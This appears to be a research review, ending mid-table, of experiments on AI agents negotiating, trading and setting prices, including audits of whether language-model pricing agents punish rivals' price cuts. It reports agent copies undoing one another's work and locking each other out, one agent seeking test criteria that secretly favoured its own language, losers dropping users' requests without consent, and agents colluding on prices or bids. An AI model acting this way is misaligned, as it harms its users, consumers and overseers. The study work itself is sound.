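Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded their users' belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees received $100 each and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. They had no further say until the market closed. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

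Anthropic also ran three parallel markets with the same people and goods. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent charged $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did, when the average price was about $20. Participants did not notice the difference, and rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fair midpoint.

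The better prices transferred money between users, since every dollar an Opus seller gained came from a buyer. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Some of those deals may have created value that would otherwise have been lost, and others may simply have gone to an Opus user instead of a Haiku user.

Stance seemed to matter much less than the model. Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, while others told them to open with very low offers and negotiate hard. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. After accounting for that, the difference was about $1 and no longer significant.

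However, the market was too small to rule out an effect. The p-value reported for that last difference of about a dollar implies a range of roughly −$0.80 to +$2.70, and the top of that range is as large as the advantage of having Opus as a seller. The participants also chose their own instructions, so this was not a controlled test of stance. A cooperative stance should help most when agents can trade one issue against another, and a market for second-hand goods offers few chances to do that.

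Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller gap between models in retail price negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. It also describes an agent that was too willing to agree and paid $900 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, although the buyer wanted to spend $500. That purchase would count as a success if the measure were deals reached. A high rate of agreement is good for a user only if the agent will walk away from a bad deal.

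### When one side of the market runs short

An agent that is too tough also fails when its customers have alternatives. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that develops negotiating software, simulated a freight market with nine kinds of such software on each side. Every carrier bargained over price with every shipper at once, and a matching procedure then paired them. Shippers preferred the lowest price they had agreed and carriers the highest, so a carrier could agree on a price with a shipper and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

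The researchers ran the market in balance, with nine carriers and nine shippers, then with two carriers removed, and then with two shippers removed instead. The table shows how often four of the carriers got a job and their average margin, in dollars, over the route's reference price. A negotiation that didn't lead to a job counts as $0 in the average.

| Carrier's software | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
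| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned by trial and error, without rivals | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Learned by trial and error, against rivals | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| Calculates its most profitable offer | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
| Fixed rules | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

The carrier trained without rivals held out for high prices. That worked best of all when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it lost most jobs to cheaper carriers, though the few it got still paid well, about $250 each. Its training had rewarded it for closing deals on good terms but had never included a competitor that could take a deal away.

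Training against rivals fixed this problem, and the agent nearly always got a job, but it did so by accepting low prices. It could not learn to hold out when it had good alternatives, because the input for how its other negotiations were going always had the same neutral value during training.

None of the agents adapted during the tournament, but the table gives a rough idea of what switching would have been worth. A carrier that used the tough agent in the first two markets and the calculating one when shippers were scarce would have averaged about $103 across the three. The tough agent alone averaged $91, and the calculating agent alone averaged $78. This assumes that the carrier knows which side is scarce and that its rivals would have behaved the same way, so the true gain could be smaller.

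Whether a softer stance counts as cooperation depends on which relationship one considers. A carrier that lowers its price cooperates with the shipper but competes with the other carriers. If the carriers had jointly refused to lower their prices when shippers were scarce, none would have lost jobs to a cheaper rival, but shippers would have paid more.

The researchers also entered nine language models. The models lost significantly to the two strongest of the other agents in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, got a job every time as carriers but accepted prices $113 and $136 below the reference on average, the same problem the iPhone buyer had. All nine were older open models, so the result is weak evidence of what the frontier models of 2026 would do.

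### Opponents that change partway through

In *Project Deal* and the freight market, agents kept the stance they started with. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested how language models respond when their opponent switches strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When a cooperative opponent started to defect, the models' cooperation rate immediately dropped by about 20% and then slowly recovered. When the opponent instead began to mix cooperation with defection, the rate swung by about 5% in either direction before settling.

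The drop is what one would expect from a conditional cooperator. The recovery is harder to interpret, because going back to cooperation makes sense only if the new opponent would cooperate in return. Against an opponent that now always defects, each round of cooperation earns 0 instead of 1, so a model that goes back to cooperating is exploited. This measure counts recovered cooperation as successful adaptation in both cases.

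Singh and colleagues also compared the models with ten people. The abstract says the models adapted about as fast as people or faster, but the introduction says they adapted more slowly. The reported payoffs also look wrong. After a switch, the best model reportedly cooperated in 66.8% of rounds and earned 4.01 on average. If both figures cover the same rounds, it could have earned at most 3.66, even against an opponent that always cooperated.

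*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested a case in which the two sides do meet again. Two agents running on Gemini each chose a quantity in every round and earned that quantity times (15 − the sum of both quantities). At the Nash equilibrium, each chooses 5 and earns 25. Their combined earnings are highest when each chooses 3.75 and earns 28.1.

Both agents began at 5. In the second round, one dropped to 4 on its own, which lowered its earnings by 1 and raised the other's from 25 to 30. The other soon followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. The agent that went first had risked very little for a gain of about 3 in every later round.

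The researchers then forced one agent to raise its quantity to 5.625, its most profitable choice for a single round, and the other raised its quantity to 5 in response. When the researchers forced the first agent down to 2.5, the second immediately returned to 3.75. Cooperation faded near the end, as theory predicts, and in the last round an agent chose the quantity that earned it the most.

These agents punished, forgave and cooperated again, which is the behaviour the cooperative programme aims for. But the same formula also describes two sellers with no costs who face a price of 15 minus their total output. If each seller cuts output from 5 to 3.75, the price rises from 5 to 7.5. The sellers together gain 6.25, and their customers lose about 21.9.

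### Queues, shared code and conflicting instructions

When agents share a resource, competition can waste it. In one of the August 2026 tests, Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. An agent that slowed down alone would have fallen behind the others, so no agent could fix the problem by itself.

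Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but says whether this works would depend on the agents' prompts and motives. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other still all defected at once.

In another test, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. None of the copies knew about the others at first. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to undo one another's work and block one another's access.

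Whether the agents stopped depended on the model. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model and counted a truce when all three agents agreed to a resolution. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview settled within two hours. In many successful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They then apologised, cleaned up and asked a human to step in.

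The 98% includes some aggression, because the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and their greater skill made them faster at both. Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by testing which language ran fastest and letting the winner take over. One of them looked for test criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for without the users' agreement, though this was probably better than four hours of sabotage.

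Agents can also avoid conflict by barely working together, so counting conflicts alone doesn't show how well they cooperate. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game from shared code. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes, but most never made it into the game, often because they conflicted with one another. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still got most of their changes accepted.

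### Making it safe to keep a bargain

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, kept the agents the same and changed the market's rules. Their simulated market had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3, each instructed to care only about its own total. An agent could make one of three goods. Each unit it made lowered its total by 1, and each unit it consumed of the other two goods raised its total by 3, so it had to trade to gain anything. In any trade, it could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing.

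The agents could always talk to one another. Ng and Shen tested that market on its own and with seven mechanisms added, for 200 rounds each. They also brought in saboteurs that always cheated: 4 after round 50, 8 after round 100 and 16 after round 150. The table shows the average total for an honest agent.

| Mechanism added | Total over 200 rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Mediation: a neutral party carries out the trade if both sides ask it to | 1,556 |
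| Rewiring: agents can drop trading partners and seek new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance: an automatic regulator fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 852 |
| Sanctions: an agent pays 1 to make another lose 3 | 685 |

Mediation lets an agent cooperate without trusting its partner. It cost nothing and took one step, and the agents used it for 58% of their trades.

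Contracts did worse here than no mechanism at all, although they scored highest in CoopEval's simple games. Using a contract took effort, since an agent had to propose it, wait for a signature and then deliver, and the number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. Agents also broke about a fifth of the contracts that came due.

Ng and Shen say sanctions did poorly because agents free-rode, each leaving the punishing to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had used the sanctions, the market should have done about as well as the one without any mechanism. The market with sanctions did much worse (189 against 318) even in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteurs arrived. Perhaps the agents used the sanctions on one another.

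Each market ran only once, so the ranking is uncertain. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple saboteurs with ones that ran on a language model, the first version of the new saboteurs raised honest agents' totals by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs were useful as extra trading partners. The increase could also have been chance, and in that case mediation's 15% lead over rewiring could be chance too. The gap between mediation and sanctions is much harder to explain by chance.

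The most damaging saboteurs cut honest agents' totals by 13%, partly by spreading rumours. They cited real trades from the public record and added claims about motives that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also wasted honest agents' time with attractive offers they never meant to honour. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%. So an agent that changes its stance because of rumours may turn against a good partner.

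### Bidders who lower their bids together

In the marketplace, the gains from cooperation came from trade, and honest agents did not get them at anyone's expense. The other game that Yao and colleagues studied is more ambiguous. Two agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, such as network capacity. Each receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to either of them, a bidder's net gain is

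2 × own bid / (sum of both bids) − own bid

At the Nash equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5. If both cut their bids to 0.1, each still gets half the resource and pays a fifth as much.

| Bids | Gain of bidder 1 | Gain of bidder 2 | Owner's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 and 0.1 (bidder 1 defects) | 1.21 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

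The agents learned to bid low together. In one run, the first agent bid 0.1 while the second bid 0.2. The first decided to stay at 0.1 because it was already earning more than at the start and expected the second to follow.

Yao and colleagues call the result the social optimum, but their total counts only the bidders. With the owner's revenue included, every row of the table adds up to 2. When the bidders moved from 0.5 to 0.1, they gained 0.8 and the owner lost the same amount. Cooperation here only moved money from the owner to the bidders, whereas in the machine example it changed what the seller delivered.

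When bidders all agree to bid less, the harm depends on what the bids are for. If a network's owner needs the revenue to maintain and extend it, the bidders are doing what rival buyers do when they rig an auction. But some bids raise no revenue for anyone. In Anthropic's job queue, requests worked like bids because an agent that sent more could expect more turns, but they only used up the system's capacity. If those agents had all cut their requests together, no outsider would have lost anything.

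The bidders got the idea from their prompt, which explained that lowering all bids by the same factor would save everyone money. It also told them to aim for low bids and punish an opponent that took advantage. Agents told to maximise only the current round's gain moved to the Nash equilibrium. Agents given the longer-term goal without the hint changed their behaviour slowly and reached different outcomes depending on their first moves.

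In groups of more than two, the agents cooperated only if they could see each other's individual choices. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though the total is enough for an agent to work out its own payoff. An owner worried about agents bidding low together might therefore publish the total and keep individual bids private.

### When a shift helped

A more cooperative stance created value when more than money was at stake. It could, for example, lead to a better delivery date, save a deal that would otherwise have failed or keep a queue from jamming. When the item would have sold anyway and only its price was unsettled, a change of stance could at best move money from one side to the other.

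The agent also had to limit what it could lose by cooperating. A mediator limited that loss in the marketplace, and a firm price limit would have done so for the iPhone buyer. In the quantity game, the agent that moved first risked only 1 in a single round. An agent that reveals its lowest acceptable price risks nearly everything it hoped to gain from the deal.

Agents adjusted best when they could see what had changed. An agent can observe quantities, individual bids and a shortage of customers, or at least estimate them from its own dealings. It cannot judge a partner's motives this way, and the saboteurs in the marketplace took advantage of that. Agents also had little reason to keep cooperating near their last round.

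All of these conditions can also hold when agents gain at the expense of outsiders. The low bidders could see each other's bids, risked little and had several rounds ahead of them, and the owner lost 80% of its revenue.

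## Do agents punish a rival that cuts its price?

Some people see collusion in the experiments, and others see habit or error. They mostly agree about the prices but disagree about whether an agent would punish a rival's price cut harshly enough to make it unprofitable or keep pricing as before.

Price records often can't show whether an agent would punish a rival for cutting its price. If both agents charge 1.81 in every period, the record looks the same whether or not they would retaliate, because neither ever cuts its price.

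### Prices that move together

When prices do vary, researchers can check whether one seller's price tends to fall after the other's. Fish and colleagues found this pattern for GPT-4. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the pattern and the agents' notes suggest that LLM agents avoid price cuts partly because they expect retaliation, and that their behaviour when prices do fall resembles punishment.

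But a seller that cares only about the current period also lowers its price when a rival does. In the two-seller pricing game, its most profitable price is about 1.62 when the rival charges 1.81 and about 1.54 when the rival charges 1.63. It therefore responds to a cut of 0.18 with a cut of 0.077, or 0.43 per unit of the rival's cut. It does this to maximize its current profit, not to punish the rival. Tran and Yu put this ordinary response at 0.29 to 0.44 per unit, depending on the prices and the size of the cut.

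They also show that the pattern can be badly misleading as evidence of punishment. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the same kind of prompt that Fish and colleagues had used, but told it that only the current period's profit counted, so it had no reason to punish. Yet its price rose by 0.21 for each one-unit increase in its rival's previous price, twice as much as GPT-4's had.

### Cutting a price in a cloned market

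In their audit, Tran and Yu adapt the forced-deviation test that Calvano and colleagues used on Q-learning agents. LLM agents are harder to test because they choose their words partly at random, so prices can differ between two runs by chance. The researchers therefore pause a market and clone it, including the agents' histories and notes. In the clone, they force one agent to change its price for a single period, then let both markets continue with the same random draws. Any later difference between the two markets should come from the forced change.

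The two versions of a cloned market did not match perfectly even when the researchers intervened in neither. Rivals gave identical answers in 94–98% of calls to a model on the researchers' own machines, but in only 23–45% of calls to one of OpenAI's models. This mismatch makes the OpenAI results noisier but does not bias them towards either conclusion.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, but in the clone one of them cuts its price to 1.63 for one period and then returns to 1.81. The table shows what the cut is worth to that seller, depending on what its rival does next. The last column weights the next period's profit at 95% and gives the total as a share of one period's Nash profit.

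| Rival's next price | Response per unit of the cut | Gain in the period of the cut | Change in the next period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.81 (ignores the cut) | 0 | +0.039 | 0 | +18% |
| 1.73 (follows as a short-sighted seller would) | 0.43 | +0.039 | −0.042 | 0% |
| 1.63 (matches the cut) | 1 | +0.039 | −0.098 | −24% |

The audit checks whether an agent responds to a rival's price cut more strongly than a short-sighted seller would, and whether the cut is unprofitable for the rival. The rule behind the response doesn't matter, because an agent that simply copies its rival's last price can enforce a high price as well as one that plans its retaliation.

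In one of the audit's three further parts, the researchers run placebo agents, which cannot collude because they either consider only the current period or have no rival. If a placebo reaches the same price as the tested agents, or responds to a price cut in the same way, that price or response is not evidence of a threat to punish price cuts.

The researchers also change the units to test whether sellers respond to the market or follow a fixed rule about numbers. If every cost and every amount a buyer will pay is multiplied by ten, then the Nash price, the monopoly price and any collusive price between them are multiplied by ten too. Sellers who respond to the market should end up at the same relative point between the Nash and monopoly prices, but an agent that follows a fixed rule will not. For the same reason, the researchers vary the market's depth (the amount of random trading by others)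 in the trading market, where informed agents profit by trading cautiously.

The last test used agents known to punish, to make sure that the method detects them. Agents running on the open model Qwen3-8B were told to hold the monopoly price and to respond to a rival's price cut by charging the Nash price for one period. They lowered their price by 1.72 for each unit of the rival's cut, and the rival lost money by cutting.

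### Q-learning agents punish cuts, and rises

The audit confirms that Q-learning agents punish price cuts in the pricing game. One period after an agent was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the agent that cut first lost money overall. Short-sighted Q-learners, used as a placebo, showed no reliable response.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) examined runs individually, which can show variation that averages hide. Its agents punished a forced price cut in every run that had reached an equilibrium, some more harshly than others. In about 20% of the runs where a cut was profitable, the rival still punished it, but too weakly to deter it, and more learning did not make the punishment stronger.

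*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites Epivent and Lambin's finding that Q-learning agents also start a price war when a rival raises its price. Tran and Yu reproduced this. When one agent was forced to raise its price by 10%, the other cut its price by 1.26 times the size of the rise. This would be odd behaviour for a cartel member, since a rival's higher price sends it more customers. It suggests that the agents have learned to react to any surprise with low prices before returning to their usual ones, rather than to recognise undercutting.

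The finding weakens the case for describing these agents as cartel members protecting a price, but undercutting is still deterred because a seller that tries it does worse. The harder problem is that a test of one kind of price cut can miss others that would be profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* describes work that checked every possible departure by one seller in a game with two prices, and notes that the same check is infeasible with 15 prices.

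### The same profit with and without a threat

For the most original part of the audit, Tran and Yu trained small language models themselves, mostly Qwen3-0.6B. Before training, this model typically charged 8.60 for a product that cost the seller 1, sold very little and ignored its rival. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes an answer more likely when it led to more profit than the alternatives the model had tried. They counted later profit as well as current profit, with a discount factor of 0.9, so an agent could in principle learn that punishing a price cut is profitable.

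They varied the rival that the agent faced in training. One rival was a copy of the agent. Another played tit-for-tat, charging whatever the agent had charged the period before. A third, the cheater, charged the monopoly price, but from the third period on it undercut that price by 10–25% about half the time. It stopped undercutting for a while only if the agent responded with a price war, meaning a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the cheater's own price.

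After training, the researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself and forced one of them to cut its price by 10%. The table gives the results for the first training run with each rival. The last column is again a share of one period's Nash profit.

| Rival in training | Profit index | Response per unit of the cut | Gain from the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the agent | 0.10 | 0.00 | −8% |
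| Tit-for-tat | 0.96 | 0.00 | +39% |
| Cheater | 0.96 | 1.00 | −18% |

The agent trained against its own copies learned to add a fixed 0.50 to its cost. The pair did this for all but 2 of the 8,000 prices they set, and 0.50 was close to the Nash markup of 0.473. When the researchers multiplied all amounts by ten, the Nash markup rose to 4.73, but the agent still added 0.50, and its profit fell to about a tenth of the Nash level. A copy never undercuts systematically, so this training gave the agent no reason to watch its rival's price.

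This habit happened to produce a competitive price, but a habit can also look like a cartel. In the trading market, an agent trained the same way learned to order one unit for each 1 by which the asset's value exceeded what others expected. With two traders who each order b units per 1 of value, in a market of depth s, the position between competition (0) and the cartel (1) is

4 × (1 − 1.41 × b / s)

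With b = 1 and a depth of 2, this gives 1.17. The measured value was 1.18, and the two agents earned as much as a cartel would. Another training run, at a depth of 1, produced the same habit, but there it meant trading far more aggressively than competitors would (−1.62). The agent placed the same orders when it had no rival.

The two agents trained against tit-for-tat were deterred from cutting prices, although neither would have punished the other for it. Each had learned that a low price brings a low price in return, so it charged 2.00, twice its cost and slightly above the monopoly price. But neither had learned to respond to a price cut, because a tit-for-tat rival never cuts first. Either could have gained by undercutting the other, but neither did. The result was the same in all three training runs.

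The pair trained against the cheater also charged 2.00 and earned the same profit, but these agents enforced the price. They had learned to copy the cheater's last price, not to wage the price war, because matching the cheater's cut was profitable until it returned to the monopoly price, which it soon did. When two such agents met, the same rule made cutting unprofitable. A firm could easily produce an enforcer by accident, since it is sensible to prepare an agent for rivals that undercut it.

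The punishment for cutting a price is weak. The next table, calculated from the demand formula, shows what a seller charging 2.00 gains in the period when it cuts its price and what it loses in the next period, when it returns to 2.00 and its rival copies the lower price.

| Cut from 2.00 | Gain in the period of the cut | Loss when the rival copies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, to 1.90 | 0.051 | 0.047 |
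| 10%, to 1.80 | 0.088 | 0.097 |
| 20%, to 1.60 | 0.094 | 0.190 |

Copying a rival's price deters large cuts but not small ones, partly because a price of 2.00 is too high even for a monopolist. Tran and Yu measured the same pattern. Cuts of up to 5% raised profit, cuts of 20% lowered it, and cuts of 10% were close to break-even.

Only four of the nine runs against the cheater met the standard for enforcement, two of them narrowly. In three others, the agents held a high price and matched a 10% cut, but then took turns charging the lower price. The agent that had cut first was the cheaper seller every other period, so its cut was profitable. In the remaining two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With so few runs, the true share of enforcers could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Three of nine pairs based on other small models enforced a high price, as did all three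 runs with a different training method, though one of those did so only narrowly. The rule also depended partly on the particular numbers used. When prices were multiplied by ten, two of the seven Qwen3-0.6B pairs that had held a high price no longer did.

### Why the agents never learned the price war

An agent facing the cheater would have earned about 5% more over a 16-period session by holding the monopoly price and answering each price cut with a price war than by matching the cheater's price, but no language model learned to do this without help. Although a price war cost the agent 27% of one period's Nash profit, it stopped the cheating for ten periods.

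The reason is that this kind of training can only strengthen responses the model already tries. In each run, Qwen3-0.6B tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a rival's price cut. It can match the cut by copying a number from the prompt, but the prompt doesn't include the price it would charge in a price war. Untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters tried a price war no more often. Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned to use one in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

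When Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with a price war during training, the agent learned to wage price wars in all four runs. In three of them, it then did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced it to, for instance only early in a session. So the absence of price wars seems to depend on what the agents happen to try. The experiment doesn't rule out that larger models or longer training would produce them.

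### What prompted models do

Most pricing agents built on language models have had no such training, only a prompt. Tran and Yu tested nine models with only a prompt in the pricing game, and just one punished a rival for cutting its price.

Some of the others charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Pairs of agents running on the open model Phi-4 charged a price 85% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. When the researchers multiplied all amounts by ten, as if switching from dollars to dimes, the same pairs ended up slightly below the Nash price. This change of unit changed the result in six of the seven set-ups where the researchers tried it with their own prompt.

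In the trading market, none of the models punished a rival without being instructed to. In 140 tests, the rival's response was significantly above zero in two, about as many as chance would produce. But these traders earned no more than they would have under competition, so they had no cartel to protect, which weakens the evidence that agents don't punish.

The model that punished was GPT-5.2, set to reason at length and given one of the prompts from Fish and colleagues. When a rival cut its price by 10%, the model matched the cut in full, lowering its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the rival's cut. A short-sighted seller at the same prices would have lowered its price by 0.37 per unit. A version told that only the current period counted lowered its price by 0.45 per unit, and only for one period.

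Yet with GPT-5.2, prices settled at cartel-like levels in only two of eight sessions, and average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. In another session, both sellers stayed at 2.56, far above the monopoly price, and earned about 40% less than at Nash. One agent's notes contained a rule to match any price below 2.55, so it was defending a price that hurt both sellers.

Tran and Yu then reran the test in the two cartel-like sessions, where the sellers charged about 1.81 and 1.87, and forced six price cuts in each. The rival matched each cut almost exactly. On average, the seller that cut lost 28% of a period's Nash profit in the first session and 41% in the second. They chose these sessions after seeing the prices, so the result shows that GPT-5.2 can defend a high price, but not how often it would reach one.

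In a further check on the session at 1.81, the researchers changed the goal to current profit but kept the prices, the history and the agents' notes, including a plan to match cuts. The rival then lowered its price by only 0.40 for each unit of a cut, about what a short-sighted seller would do. This supports the view that GPT-5.2 matches cuts for the sake of later profit. But the seller that cut its price lost about as much as before, because its own prices in the following periods also changed. It is therefore well established that this model matches cuts, but less certain that the matching makes them unprofitable.

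The audit did not include GPT-4, whose near-monopoly prices started the debate about LLM agents, or frontier models from companies other than OpenAI. It also forced price cuts that lasted only one period, so an agent that tolerates a brief cut but punishes a lasting one would have appeared harmless.

### Writing about price wars and waging them

GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Open models did so in up to 16%, but none of these models retaliated. Six of 40 final plans from gpt-oss-20b contained a rule to match a rival's lower price, yet in tests these agents followed price cuts less than a short-sighted seller would have.

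Talk of cooperation did not predict punishment either. When Tran and Yu gave pairs of Qwen3-8B traders a message channel, about 80% of the relevant messages proposed acting together. One suggested that they "coordinate to buy cautiously and capture potential gains". But no message threatened a trader that stopped cooperating, and no agent responded when its partner was forced to deviate. The agents traded so aggressively that they lost money.

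When Fish and colleagues implanted plans in GPT-4, the agent tried to avoid a price war, but the experiment did not show whether a rival would ever start one. Most of the models in the audit would not. Two agents can therefore both keep their prices up to avoid a price war that neither would start, much like the pair trained against tit-for-tat.

### Does the reason for a high price matter?

Keppo and colleagues would object that this is the wrong question, because they argue that the harm to consumers comes from elevated prices rather than the process that produces them. Nobody, including the firm that uses it, can fully explain why a language model chooses a price. Courts cannot inspect the reasoning of human executives either, so enforcement targets conduct. Keppo and colleagues conclude that measuring outcomes is currently the only feasible way to diagnose collusion.

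A price of 2.00 harms buyers whether or not the threat of punishment keeps it there. The average buyer's gain is 0.275 at that price, compared with 0.715 at the Nash price. An authority that waited for proof of punishment before acting would leave many customers paying too much.

Their conclusion about diagnosis is harder to accept. A forced price cut shows how agents act in a situation that their ordinary behaviour never produces, so nobody has to infer what an agent is thinking. The real obstacle is practical, because the test needs a market that someone can copy. Tran and Yu suggest testing deployed agents in a replica of their market, or comparing forced cuts across similar markets, though the comparison would be less precise.

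The cause of a high price also affects how long it is likely to last. Tran and Yu paired an agent trained against tit-for-tat with one trained against the cheater. Both charged 2.00, so the difference between them wasn't visible in their prices. The tit-for-tat-trained agent lost 49% of a period's Nash profit when the researchers forced it to cut its price by 10%, while the other agent gained 40% when forced to make the same cut.

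So if both sellers are merely deterred, the high price lasts only until one of them tries a lower price and finds it more profitable. That could take a long time, and agents that have stopped experimenting may never try. If the rival matches price cuts, a seller that makes a large cut loses money and has good reason to return to the high price.

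## Do high prices survive different rivals and more sellers?

Most experiments so far put two copies of the same agent in a market with no other sellers. Sceptics think the high prices depend on this setup. A copy is easy to predict, and with only one rival it is obvious who cut the price. Competing firms buy software from different vendors, give it different goals and data, and often face several rivals. But a market with different agents could also have higher prices than one with identical agents, if one agent keeps its price high and the others follow.

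### Differences in patience and data

Keppo and colleagues derive two predictions from the theory of repeated pricing. A high price lasts only if every seller is patient enough not to cut it, so one impatient seller can bring it down. Unequal data also weakens a high price, because a seller can undercut a rival that doesn't see its prices. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ, the seller keeps its price high only when

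δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

In the two-seller pricing game, the patience threshold for keeping the price high is 0.39 if the rival notices every cut, 0.56 if it notices half and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. If the rival never notices, no amount of patience is enough.

Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents running on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (short-sighted). A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. They ran each pairing ten times.

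| Pairing | Price | Above the Nash price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | 21% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning agent that no longer learns | 1.51 | 2% |
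| Patient agent and a Q-learning agent that still learns | 1.58 | 8% |

Prices moved as predicted in both cases, but they may have stayed high for reasons other than weakened collusion. In one run with unequal data, the agent without price data charged 1.60 and stayed there. The other tried higher prices, then settled at 1.55. Against a price of 1.60, the most profitable price for a single period is about 1.53, so the better-informed agent was competing almost normally. Prices stayed above the Nash level because its rival didn't react.

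Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely lowered the price, though the agents took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model held its price steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed. The larger model then cut its price to 1.75, just below the smaller one's 1.80. At those prices it earns about 15% more.

A check with GPT-5-mini complicates the claim that differences between agents protect customers. On average, two patient agents charged 2.31, a patient and a short-sighted agent charged 2.00, and two agents with unequal data charged 2.09. Keppo and colleagues count this as the same pattern, since both differences lowered the price. But 2.31 is far above the monopoly price of 1.925. If both sellers in each pair charged that pair's average price, the profit index would be 0.14 for the patient pair and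 0.96 for the pair with mixed patience. The mixed pair charged customers less but came much closer to full monopoly profit.

### Rivals an agent has not met before

Each Q-learning agent in the table had trained against another Q-learning agent until its choices stopped changing. When these agents were then paired with an LLM agent, prices never settled. In one run, the LLM agent held its price at 1.59 and wrote that stability would encourage cooperation. The Q-learning agent kept jumping between prices, and the LLM agent eventually cut its price to 1.51.

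Facing a new rival, a Q-learning agent reaches rows of its Q-table that it has rarely visited, where its estimates are poor. This could explain why cooperation broke down, but the test was short. Even the agent that was still learning had only 1,000 periods, while Q-learning agents usually need hundreds of thousands. For runs that never settled, Keppo and colleagues report the lower of the two final prices, which understates these results relative to the others in the results table. The test also differs from replacing one partner after two agents have settled on a high price together.

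Unfamiliar rivals don't always bring prices down. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired an LLM agent with a seller that followed a simple rule. The cheaper seller got every sale, and the two split sales if their prices were equal. The rule-based seller raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step otherwise. From the third period, the LLM agent matched that price, so both made sales and the rule-based seller kept raising its price. By period 21, both charged the maximum of 0.36.

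The same kind of agent did badly against a learning algorithm that could work out what every price would have earned. The algorithm priced one or two steps below the LLM agent and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods the LLM agent stopped pricing high, and both prices fell to about 0.19. These examples are illustrations rather than replicated tests, but they show that an agent that can hold a high price with one unfamiliar rival may fail to do so with another.

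### Who holds the price up and who profits

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested mixes of commercial models in a four-seller market. It used the demand formula from the two-seller game, with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The agents ran on the cheapest models from four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning at its lowest setting. Each agent saw the last 20 periods and its own short notes. Lee ran each of the eleven mixes 20 times, for 200 periods per run.

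| Models running the four sellers | Profit index | Average price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
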